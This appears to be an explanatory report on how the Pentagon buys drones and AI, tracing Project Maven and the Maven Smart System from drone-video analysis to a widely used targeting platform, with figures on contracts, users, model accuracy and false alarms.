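# Pentagon adoption of AI and drones: Project Maven and the speed of defense procurement

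## Background: how the Pentagon buys weapons and what drones and targeting software do

The United States Department of Defense, often called the Pentagon after its headquarters, spends more on contracts than all other federal agencies combined. In fiscal year 2024 it committed $445 billion, compared with $310 billion for the other agencies, according to the *Defense Primer* (2026) on contractors from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which writes background papers for members of Congress. Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War, a secondary name under an executive order.

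Some of that money goes to artificial intelligence and drones. Project Maven, begun in 2017, is the Pentagon's effort to apply AI to surveillance data and targeting. American forces have flown drones for much longer, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed what armies want from them. Both sides now build cheap drones in very large numbers, lose them quickly, and alter the designs as the enemy's defenses change. The American procurement system evolved to buy ships, aircraft and missiles that take years to develop and then serve for decades. People disagree about whether that system can keep pace with the newer technology, partly because they define pace differently.

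### Who takes part in a purchase

The military services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) do most of the buying. Their program offices manage development and contracts, and their troops use the resulting systems. Since November 2025, program managers have answered to portfolio acquisition executives, each accountable for a group of related programs (Lopez, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, 2026). The Secretary of Defense's office, which is above the services, sets the rules and includes an under secretary who is by federal law the department's chief acquisition officer (CRS, *Defense Acquisition Reform*, 2025).

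Congress typically passes two defense laws a year. The authorization act sets policy and approves programs, and the appropriations act provides the money. Congress divides that money into separate accounts, so it decides both how much the department may spend and what kind of spending is allowed.

Five companies (Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics) received 30 percent of the Pentagon's contract money in fiscal 2024, with Lockheed Martin alone receiving 11 percent. They usually act as prime contractors, or "primes," which deal directly with the government and hire other firms as subcontractors. Newer firms, many of them funded by venture capital, receive far less. Defense start-ups won 1.3 percent of Pentagon contract money in 2025, up from 0.6 percent a year earlier, according to *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), an essay from the Center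 for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon's main link to these firms is the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which opened in 2015 and works only on prototyping and fielding commercial technology, according to CRS's *The Defense Innovation Ecosystem* (2026).

### From requirement to fielding

A purchase starts with a requirement, a statement of what the weapon must do. For years, larger requirements went through a department-wide review called JCIDS. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to end that process in August 2025. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025), one service official welcomed the speed but wondered whether the department would be moving faster "in the right direction."

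Next, each service proposes its budget for the next five years, and the Secretary's office combines the proposals into the department's share of the president's annual request, which is due by law by the first Monday in February. A five-year spending plan normally accompanies the request, although the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) noted that the department released none in 2026. According to CRS's *Defense Primer* (2026) on procurement, research and development money generally pays for a major program until it passes "Milestone C," the approval to begin production, and procurement money pays for it afterwards. Congress normally provides the whole cost of each usable item in a single year, and the department then has three years to commit the funds.

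The program office awards a contract, and the company builds test versions of the weapon. The services run trials, and for important programs an independent test office in the Pentagon judges whether the weapon works as intended before troops receive it. Production usually begins at a low rate and rises once the tests go well. In the last stage, called fielding, units get the weapon along with the training and spare parts they need to use it.

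How firmly the early stages bind the later ones matters more than their order. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, contrasts linear and iterative development. In linear development, the buyer fixes the requirements at the start and then measures the program against that first plan. In iterative development, the requirements change as tests show what is possible. The developer first delivers a "minimum viable product," a version with just enough in it to be useful, and improves it in later rounds. GAO found that iterative development is common among leading companies but rare in weapon programs.

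A weapon that gets through the budget stage becomes a program of record, an approved program with its own line in the defense budget. Congress can still cut that line, but the services include the weapon in their plans for future spending, training and repairs, which gives a company a basis to borrow and build factories. CNAS describes the change as a leap from yearly purchases in the tens of millions of dollars to multiyear funding of $100 million or more.

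### The valley of death

Many inventions never get from prototype to use by troops. Magnuson describes the usual case in *Valley of Death*. A small company receives a couple of million dollars to develop something that troops could use, and it delivers a working prototype as promised. But its customer has no money available to field the technology, and the company runs out of cash while the customer works through the budget process. People in the defense business call this gap the valley of death.

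A prototype can stall even when the military is interested in it. A budget drawn up before the prototype worked has no line for it, and the officers who liked it in trials seldom control the accounts that could pay for thousands more. CNAS adds that new weapons rarely get new money, so a service has to shrink or end an older program, which has a contractor and a constituency to defend it. In the essay, Brian Katz also argues that the gap now comes later, as more start-ups reach production but then stall on yearly orders without ever becoming programs of record. Katz works for a venture-backed defense company and so has an interest in the remedy, but his account of who controls the money does not depend on that.

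Nobody knows exactly how many prototypes fail to reach production. The Belfer Center at Harvard estimates that about 5 percent of companies move from the second phase of the government's small-business research program, which pays for prototypes, to the third, which is follow-on work paid for from other funds. A low figure does not prove failure, because some prototypes should be dropped. Even a rough figure is missing for the special contracts that the Pentagon uses for prototypes. *GAO Says DOD Lacks Crucial Info On Prototype Deals* (Lyskawa, 2025) reports GAO's finding that the department does not track whether these contracts lead to production.

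### Types of drone

The Pentagon sorts uncrewed aircraft into five groups by weight, altitude and speed. Group 1 covers drones under 20 pounds, Group 2 those up to 55 pounds, Group 3 those up to 1,320 pounds, and Groups 4 and 5 the large aircraft. CRS's *Defense Primer* (2024) on drone categories notes that the groups do not account for price or how long an aircraft should last. Both matter a great deal in procurement, so sorting drones by what they do is more useful here.

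FPV ("first-person view") drones are the smallest of the attack types. The pilot wears a headset that shows live video from the drone and usually flies it, with its explosive charge, straight into the target. The drones' range is short; in an American trial in early 2026, one task was to hit a target 10 kilometers away. At a March 2026 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, Owen West, then the Pentagon's senior adviser on small drones, said the department had been paying $30,000 or $40,000 for a small drone of a kind that cost its adversaries about $500. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* cites an estimate by RUSI, a British defense institute, that small drones account for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian systems damaged or destroyed in Ukraine.

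Long-range one-way attack drones look more like small airplanes. Like cruise missiles, they carry a built-in warhead for hundreds of miles and are destroyed when they strike, but they cost a small fraction as much. The best known is the Iranian Shahed-136, a Group 3 aircraft that Russia also uses. The United States reverse-engineered it to make a drone called LUCAS, which American forces first fired in combat, against Iran, shortly before the March hearing.

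Uncrewed boats fall outside the five groups, which cover only aircraft. Small boats can carry explosives into a ship's hull or sensors into waters too dangerous for a crew. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon body created in 2025, handles these small boats and the larger one-way attack drones. The Navy's larger Medium Unmanned Surface Vehicle is a conventional shipbuilding effort, large enough for GAO to review it alongside destroyers and submarines.

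The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, and they cost far more than FPV drones or long-range attack drones. The service wants them to be "attritable," meaning reusable but cheap enough that a commander can risk losing them. In 2020 it suggested that attritable aircraft could cost $2 million to $20 million apiece. The House later tried to cap the price at $10 million, but the Air Force opposed the cap and the final law left it out.

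A $20 million jet costs as much as 40,000 drones at $500 each. Years of review before production may make sense for the jet, but the same review of a small drone could easily cost more than the mistake it prevents.

### Remote control and autonomy

A pilot normally steers an FPV drone by radio, using live video from the drone. Each drone in the air needs its own trained pilot, who loses control if the radio link fails. Hills and buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. Electronic warfare, which includes jamming radio links and faking satellite navigation signals, can cut the link much earlier.

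Automatic guidance in the last seconds of flight solves part of the problem. The pilot flies the drone close, picks out a target on the screen and locks on. Software then tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone into it, even if the pilot loses the video feed. A person still chooses the target and the software only has to follow and hit it, though smoke or a second vehicle of the same shape may cause it to fail.

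A more autonomous drone does more of the mission itself. It may navigate without satellite signals, search an area or recognize a type of vehicle. At the highest levels of autonomy, it may select and attack a target with no further command. The distance a drone flies without a pilot is a poor measure of its autonomy, because some one-way attack drones only fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch and do not choose the target.

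Officials often distinguish between a person "in the loop," who must approve each attack, and a person "on the loop," who supervises and can stop one. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, Senator Jack Reed worried that large numbers of autonomous systems would raise the chance of miscalculation. Travis Metz, who manages the Pentagon's small-drone purchases, told the committee that operators were on the loop "100 percent of the time" and that lawyers had reviewed every step. He also said that the next round of trials would push companies toward drones that do not need constant piloting. Both can be true, since a person on the loop only has to supervise, but Metz's statements do not establish how much time that person would have to stop an attack.

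### The steps of targeting

A drone can find a target with its camera, strike it, or do both. Armed forces use the term "kill chain" for the sequence of decisions between finding a target and hitting it. Versions differ in their number of steps but cover much the same work.

| Step | What people do | Where software can help |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Search video, radar and other data for things of military interest | Computer vision marks likely objects, so analysts need not study every frame |
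| Identify | Work out what the object is, whose it is, and whether the law allows an attack | Programs bring images, radio signals and earlier reports together on one map |
| Choose a weapon | Match the target with something in reach; weigh the danger to civilians | Programs list available weapons, compare flight times and estimate blast effects |
| Approve | A commander with the authority decides, often with legal advice | Programs assemble the file, send it to the right person and record the decision |
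| Strike | A crew or operator launches the weapon | Networks pass coordinates without retyping; guidance software steers some weapons |
| Assess | Analysts judge the damage and whether to strike again | Computer vision compares images from before and after |

Computer vision, which finds and labels objects in pictures, is used both in headquarters and on drones, where it lets the drone lock onto a target in the last seconds. According to CRS, DIU named computer vision and automatic target recognition among its priorities in July 2026. Much of the time that software saves comes from automating routine work, such as copying a file by hand from one office's system to another's. The software that grew out of Project Maven does both.

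Because the steps depend on one another, an error in one can carry into the next. If an analyst or a program mistakes a civilian truck for a rocket launcher, faster weapon selection and approval only make the mistaken strike happen sooner and leave less time for someone to notice. Judging a claim that software has sped up targeting therefore requires knowing which step it shortened and who still checks the identification.

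### Three measures of speed

"Keeping pace" can refer to three quantities. Time to first delivery runs from the start of a program until troops have something they can use. For the Pentagon's costliest programs, the expected average is now more than twelve years, according to GAO. Time to revise a design runs from the discovery of a fault or an enemy countermeasure until a corrected version reaches the front. Monthly output is the number of usable weapons factories deliver each month.

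A program can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, as the March 2026 hearing showed. Metz said the Pentagon was about to order 30,000 small attack drones, with the first due that month and the rest over five months. The first deliveries would come about eight months after Hegseth issued the order behind the program in July 2025. Planned output was 6,000 drones a month, while West said adversaries were making such weapons "by the millions." Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who had just been to Odesa, objected to the pace of updates. The Pentagon planned a new competition every six months, but the Ukrainians she met had talked of changing their drones every two weeks.

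Her comparison is a little unfair, because a competition calendar shows only how often the Pentagon chooses among products, and a manufacturer might improve its drone between rounds if the contract allows it. The two-week changes may also be new radio frequencies or software patches more often than new airframes. Still, the difference is large enough to affect the value of an order. If the Pentagon froze the design on the day it ordered, and drones at the front kept changing at the Ukrainian rate, they would go through about ten revisions before the last of the 30,000 ordered drones arrived. Higher monthly output would then mean a larger stock of outdated drones.

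The same scheme applies to software, except that output is hardly a limit. An extra copy of a targeting program costs almost nothing, so the important measures are how soon the first users get it and how quickly its makers can correct it.

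## Pentagon AI programs and the growth of Project Maven

Project Maven delivered its first software to military analysts about eight months after it began. The Pentagon then took more than eight years to order that the project's main product, the Maven Smart System (MSS), become a program of record. During that time, Maven lost a prominent supplier, moved between offices and waited for money from Congress, while its software kept gaining users.

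### Earlier attempts

The Pentagon tried to bring AI into military planning long before Maven. In 1983 its research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. The agency wanted to advance computer chips, software and machine reasoning together. Its demonstration projects were a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic copilot for the Air Force and a battle-planning system for the Navy. The initiative produced useful research but nothing close to the general machine intelligence its founders had hoped for.

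A narrower tool, DART (the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool), did better. Around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, military transport planners began using it to schedule the movement of troops and equipment. They could revise a plan in hours, much faster than with older methods. DARPA later said the savings had repaid thirty years of its spending on AI. The agency had an interest in making that claim, but planners did use DART in a real deployment, on a problem they already had. Maven also started from a specific problem.

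### The backlog of drone video

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the American military had more airborne cameras than trained analysts to watch the footage. Some drones recorded around the clock and nobody reviewed what they recorded, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon has published no precise figures on the backlog, so CSIS offers a commercial comparison. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

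Assembling the data also took time. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts had spent about 97 percent of their time getting data together and 3 percent analyzing it. These figures are his recollection, not measurements, but they suggest a problem that better image recognition alone would not have solved. Much of Maven's later growth came from working on this problem.

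Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded Project Maven with a memo on April 26, 2017. Formally named the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, it was part of the office of the under secretary for intelligence. Work gave the team a narrow first job of applying computer vision to drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. Cameron Stanley, who later led Maven and now heads the Pentagon's AI office, has described the aim as sparing people from staring at a screen for 16 hours a day, because they get tired and miss things.

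In December 2017, analysts supporting American forces in the Middle East began using the first version of Maven on video from small drones. It made many mistakes, and the team retrained it on footage from the region. GAO finds this kind of iterative development rare in weapon programs.

### Google leaves and Palantir arrives

Google supplied some of the early technology for recognizing objects in drone video. When its employees learned of the work in early 2018, several thousand signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and promise that Google would never build technology for war. The company answered that its software only flagged images for people to review. The protests continued, and in June 2018 managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

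Google described its own part correctly, since flagging an object is only the first step in targeting. The employees objected that the later steps could end in a strike. MSS has since combined those steps in one program, so the employees judged the project's direction better than the company did.

Palantir, which specializes in joining data from many sources, stepped in shortly afterwards and has remained Maven's main industry partner. Its specialty suited the problem Cukor described. Over the following years, the project grew from software that labels objects into a set of products. MSS, the one most users see, takes in the labels from Maven's computer vision and many other kinds of data.

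### New offices and a delayed transfer

While Maven was changing suppliers, the Pentagon was building a central office for AI. In June 2018 it set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under its chief information officer. The center was to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year and to run some of its own, in fields such as predictive maintenance, disaster relief and troop health, according to CRS's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). In December 2021 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the Pentagon to replace the center with the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), whose head would report directly to her.

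In 2022 the Defense Department divided Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, took over the geospatial work, including the computer vision models. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office paid for licenses for the Maven Smart System and managed the functions that deal with text. The division matched each agency's skills, but one organization now built the models while another paid for the software that displayed their results.

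The transfer soon stalled because Congress had not passed a budget for fiscal 2023 on time. It passed a continuing resolution instead, a stopgap law that extends the previous year's funding and generally bars new programs. The resolution did not provide the funding needed to move part of Maven to the CDAO. In October 2022 Margaret Palmieri, the office's deputy head, called it "the one thing" that had prevented the whole transition, as Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*. Although the software was already in use, changing which office paid for it had to wait until lawmakers settled the rest of the budget.

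In August 2025, Steve Feinberg, then deputy secretary, had the CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to him. Supporters said the move would bring research and fielding closer together. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the Joint AI Center's first director, said it would signal to the force that AI "isn't a priority." His warning has not come true for MSS, which spread faster in the following year than ever before. He may have been right about less popular projects, which have a greater need for a senior official to defend them.

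### Contracts and users

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract worth up to $480 million with Palantir for MSS. Palantir planned to start with five of the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular function. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) put the expected number of users in the thousands.

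A year later the department raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, citing growing demand. heise online's *Palantir*, a summary of a Reuters report, gives a slightly smaller increase of $750 million, for a total of $1.23 billion. The ceiling is the most the department may order under the contract and does not show how much it has spent. Some outlets have printed $13 billion, probably by misplacing a decimal point.

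The department's budget request for fiscal 2027 included more than $1.5 billion to widen access to MSS, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). That one-year request exceeds the contract's entire ceiling, which was meant to last until 2029. CSIS counts $2.3 billion in the same request, but its figure also covers the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing battles.

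MSS had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said in September 2026 that the number had been about 50,000 in January and had since passed 100,000, as Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Mazol linked the latest growth to the war with Iran, which began between those two dates. But Palantir had already said that users were doubling every six months, a rate that would have taken MSS from 20,000 users in May 2025 to the roughly 50,000 Mazol gave for January. The next doubling took up to eight months. On these rounded figures, the war sustained the existing growth rate but did not clearly raise it.

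About 5,500 Marines used MSS in the month before a training summit in August 2026, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. That figure is more useful than the user counts, which don't show how often people open the program or what they do with it. At the time, the Marine Corps' license covered only certain units and a single secret network. On October 1 a new license opened MSS to every Marine command, including the reserves, on any network that a person has permission to use. The change will probably add many accounts, but more figures like the August one are needed to show whether those Marines are using them.

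Adding MSS users also requires more computing capacity, which the department has to budget for and build. The software has to run on secure machines, and the department cannot train models on classified data in ordinary commercial data centers. Mazol called computing one of the department's biggest challenges and asked Congress to pay for government-owned data centers under the AI Arsenal program.

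### The order to make MSS a program of record

On March 9, 2026, Feinberg ordered the department to make MSS a program of record, with its own budget line, by the end of the fiscal year on September 30. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) cites Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who said the services do not take up jobs such as training and maintenance until they see that something is a program of record. She said this was why MSS lacked formal training and enough computing power.

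The new status applies only to MSS, not to Maven as a whole. Palantir stated in 2024 that Maven had become a program of record at NGA the year before. Part of the project therefore already had firm funding while MSS, its best-known product, still ran on licenses that another office bought. Maven moved from prototype to established program in stages, rather than all at once as such transitions are usually described.

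Feinberg's four-page memo contained almost two dozen instructions, which DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes. They gave the main jobs to three organizations:

- The CDAO took over the running and oversight of MSS from NGA.
- The office of the under secretary for research and engineering, to which the CDAO belongs, became responsible for approving the system's security.
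- The Army became the buyer. All MSS contracts were to move to its enterprise agreement with Palantir, a 2025 deal that lets the department buy up to $10 billion of the company's products over ten years.

Feinberg justified the change by pointing to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, weapons and commanders across all the services. He asked for a study of whether a new CJADC2 office should permanently house MSS. CSIS notes that in April 2025 GAO found the department had no framework to guide the plan and had not set concrete goals for tracking progress. MSS was a working system that officials could build the plan around.

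It is unclear whether the department met the September deadline. In early August, a Pentagon official said it was still evaluating "programmatic options." On September 22, Harper still described the change as something Feinberg had ordered, and *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) did the same on November 24. The memo allowed the research and engineering office to change the timetable if any step threatened to disrupt service to troops. Although a deputy secretary can put a program in the department's plans, only Congress can fund its budget line.

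It is also unclear who runs MSS from day to day. The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in the fall of 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The technology did not change, and Stanley still heads the office. Army Colonel Molly Solsbury had become program director for MSS by August, but an anonymous source told Vincent in November that she no longer held the job. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who did, eight months after Feinberg had promised that program-of-record status would bring clear lines of accountability.

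He also promised rigorous testing, which will be harder to deliver than it was a few years ago because Hegseth has halved the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office, according to Brennan Center for Justice research cited by Tom's Hardware (2026). A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the rushed transition had probably left security flaws, but offered no evidence of a particular flaw. Northern Command, one of the few users to comment, expected no disruption.

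### The 2026 strategy and GenAI.mil

MSS is part of a broader push. Stanley said in early 2026 that the department's earlier approach to AI had been "piecemeal" and that delivering a new capability had sometimes taken two to three years, according to GovCon Wire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026). He preferred to give soldiers a system that works about 80 percent of the time, collect their complaints and improve it, as Maven had done in 2017. This approach suits a program that sorts supply records better than one that identifies targets, because some targeting failures could kill people.

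In January 2026 the department adopted an AI strategy with seven "pace-setting projects." One develops AI agents, programs that carry out multistep tasks, for use inside MSS. The department also listed AI-enabled simulations and an effort to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours, not years." In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, Stanley's deputy, cautioned that none of the new tools would succeed unless the department first put its data in order. Disorganized data had also hindered Cukor's analysts before Maven existed.

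The Pentagon's most widely used AI service is GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Gemini from Google, which had left Maven over its staff's objections to military work. At the end of August 2026, the department announced that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok. Fortune (2026) reported that the site had 1.7 million users by then, in a workforce of 3 million.

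GenAI.mil gained 17 times as many users in nine months as MSS had gained since 2017. The gap reflects differences between the products more than differences in how they were managed. The companies had already built their chatbots for the public, and an employee can start using one without connecting it to military sensors. MSS had to take in data from systems that different contractors had built in incompatible formats, on networks that the department keeps separate for security. The Pentagon can buy general office software quickly when a civilian market has already paid for its development, but targeting software has no such market.

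### Why Maven survived

Nobody knows for certain why Maven lasted when so many prototypes did not, because it is a single case and the Pentagon keeps poor records of the failures. The Joint AI Center, which began a year after Maven, offers a partial comparison. It started with a wide mandate and projects in unrelated fields, and the department replaced it within four years. Maven started with one task and one group of users who badly wanted help and could tell the developers within days whether a new version was better.

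Early delivery also won Maven support outside the office that ran it. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested MSS in repeated exercises, so commanders could describe actual results by the time the department debated long-term funding. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) found the system in use at every combatant command by March 2026, less than two years after the contract for the first five. Unlike the typical prototype in the valley of death, Maven had senior military customers, and the intelligence office, NGA and the CDAO each paid for part of it.

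Probasco believes Maven grew so well because it had very little structure, and that it would not have done so if it had become a program of record earlier. The timing is consistent with her view, since most of the expansion came before Feinberg's order. But the lack of structure also had drawbacks, including the missing training that she herself described. Her argument is best read as advice that a software project should find its users first and become a formal program once they depend on it. This advice transfers poorly to hardware, because a headquarters can try MSS by opening a few accounts, while a drone maker needs an order large enough to justify a factory before most units can try its product.

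Palantir's size probably helped too. A company with many other customers can wait out a continuing resolution that would bankrupt a start-up. If so, Maven is weak evidence that the procurement system has become easier for small firms to work with.

### Dependence on Palantir

Maven has lost two software suppliers. Google left because its employees objected to the work. In 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in a dispute over limits on military use. Anthropic's Claude model had powered the language features of MSS. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and that connecting others to classified networks took a lot of work. In September officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

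Replacing Palantir would be much harder. A language model is one component of MSS, while Palantir's platform holds the shared map, the connections to data sources and the steps for passing targets between staff. Central Command's version alone drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Stanley said in September 2026 that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, as Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. MSS is now spreading into logistics and budgeting. This consolidation provides much of the system's value but leaves the department with fewer alternatives if the price rises or the software fails.

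Officials describe the ownership of MSS in different ways. A Marine Corps message describes it as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data and interfaces that belong to the department (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Stanley has called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product." Most likely, the government owns its data and the connections to it, while Palantir owns the underlying commercial code, which would reconcile the two descriptions. If so, the department could take its data to a competitor but would have to rebuild its working procedures and retrain more than 100,000 people.

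Palantir replies that its software works with many AI models and that other companies' programs can plug into MSS. This makes individual functions easier to replace, though each new program that plugs in gives the department another reason to keep the platform. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that if MSS became the single platform for command and control, it would lock the Pentagon in for a decade. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised concerns about the political ties of Palantir's leaders, noting that its chairman, Peter Thiel, is close to the vice president. She did not claim that those ties had won the company the work, and the system's popularity with users is enough to explain much of its growth.

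For now, the main problem with depending on Palantir is price. Google left the project, but Palantir has shown no sign of doing so and has every reason to stay. But the department asked for more than $1.5 billion for MSS access in a single year while it was still, in its own words, looking for "the best value for the American taxpayer." It will have little bargaining power unless it keeps a second supplier that can do the work.

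## How the Maven Smart System turns sensor data into strike options

Users of the Maven Smart System (MSS) work mainly with a map of friendly forces, possible targets and places that American forces must not attack. Staff can go from a mark on the map to a strike without opening another program. The military keeps the technical details secret, so outsiders know about the system from public demonstrations, officials' speeches and interviews with people who built or used it.

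### One target from sensor to strike

MSS puts data from different sensors on one map. If an enemy crew parked a missile launcher at the edge of a wood in the Middle East, the map could combine a satellite photograph of the area, drone footage of the road beside it, and a radio signal picked up by a listening post. Central Command, which covers the region, now has significantly more than the 179 data sources it had in 2024, industry sources told CSIS. MSS also takes in readiness reports from friendly units and social media posts, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025). The software converts the data formats and places each item by location. People decide which sources to connect and who has the clearance to see them.

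A computer vision model then searches the images and draws a yellow box around the launcher. Many of these detections come from NGA Maven, the imagery half of the project, which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs separately from MSS. The map also outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report. Users choose which models to run and can switch them off.

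Next, an analyst opens the image and accepts or rejects the label. The system shows what the other sensors recorded at the same spot. Staff still have to establish that the launcher belongs to the enemy and that the law allows an attack on it, then decide how urgent it is compared with other targets.

Once operators have a valid target, the software proposes weapons that could reach it and ranks them. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. These factors show how easily a weapon can reach the target, but not whether the target is worth a scarce missile or whether civilians live nearby, so the top-ranked option may not be the right one.

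The software sends the request up the chain of command, and a commander approves or refuses it. If the commander approves, the user sends the order from the same screen and a crew fires the weapon. Drones or satellites then image the site again, analysts judge the damage, and MSS stores their assessment. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

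Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Project Maven in 2026, asked the project's developers how much of the work people still do. The developers identified six points in the cycle leading to a strike where people had been involved. With MSS, computers replaced people at three of those points and people became supervisors at a fourth, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Commanders still made the final decision to strike. Her reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024, and the software has taken on more tasks since.

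Manson points out that Pentagon policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often promise that there will always be one. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which a supervisor could satisfy without examining each target. The quality of the final approval also depends on the material that reaches the commander, and by then a model has selected what the analyst looked at and an algorithm has ranked the weapons.

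### How the models learn to see

To train the detection models, people mark and name objects in thousands of images. Software compares a model's predictions with these labels and adjusts the model until the two mostly agree. Developers then test it on images that were not used in training. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labeled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. NGA planned to spend more than $700 million on labeling, probably over several years, compared with an estimated $800 million spent worldwide in one recent year, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

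Finding objects in satellite images is much harder than most commercial uses of computer vision, because the objects are small relative to the image and the enemy is usually trying to hide them. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, compared the task with that of an airport camera that matches travelers to their passports. A traveler's face fills about 80 percent of that camera's view, he told The Cipher Brief, while the object his agency wants fills about two hundredths of one percent. In a million-pixel image, that is a patch about 14 pixels square.

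Video adds another problem because the software examines each frame separately and may find an object in one frame and miss it in the next. When the Maven team took early models to Somalia, the boxes drawn around objects flickered and appeared on almost everything, so the analysts soon stopped using the models. The team sent someone to work beside the analysts and adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, since a blob might cover a weapon on the person's shoulder. The analysts began to change their minds after a model spotted someone hiding in bushes whom they had all missed.

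Models do worst when the scene differs from their training images. Maven's early data came largely from deserts, and models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people appeared against dark green jungle instead of pale dust. In Ukraine in 2022, the models struggled with snow and with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. The American targeting cell collected new satellite images and had Microsoft and Amazon retrain the models overnight, as Manson recounts in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. That is very fast by the measures of pace in the first section, but someone has to notice the failure first and have new labeled images to correct it.

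The published accuracy figures are few and old.

| Date | Task | Maven | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | People, vehicles and building types in small-drone video | About 80%, one week into use | No figure |
| Before 2022 | People in Afghanistan, then in the Philippines | 70%, then 30% | No figure |
| 2024 | Tanks in several kinds of imagery | About 60%; 30% in snow | 84% |

The first row comes from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* and the last from Bloomberg, as reported by the Kyiv Independent. Spotting a vehicle in drone video is easier than telling a tank from a truck in a satellite image, so the two rows do not show that Maven got worse between 2017 and 2024. NGA now credits Maven with improving its models to "meet or exceed" human performance, but the agency gives no percentages and has an obvious interest in reporting good results. The models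 have very likely improved since 2024, but there is no public information on how much.

None of these figures covers decoys. An inflatable launcher is made to look real from above, so a model that has learned only what launchers look like will tend to mark it as one, and an analyst looking at the same image may make the same mistake. Heat, radar or radio signals can expose a cheap decoy, but better decoys imitate those signals too.

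NGA has begun to certify its models. In August 2024 it announced a pilot program to set a government standard for their reliability (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, 2024). The next year, according to MeriTalk, Whitworth said NGA had accredited two models, one of them from Maven, using a standard record sheet for each. Two is few for a system used daily at every combatant command. Certification may also become outdated quickly if developers retrain a model overnight.

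### Why false alarms limit speed

A figure such as 60 or 84 percent measures how often a model or a person recognizes a real tank. Analysts also need to know how often the model mistakes other objects for tanks, because ordinary objects far outnumber real targets.

Suppose a hypothetical model scans 1,000,000 objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. It detects 90 percent of the launchers, which is better than the human analysts did with tanks, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other objects.

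- Real launchers flagged: 90% of 100 = 90
- Other objects flagged: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
- Share of flags that are correct: 90 of 10,089, or about 0.9%

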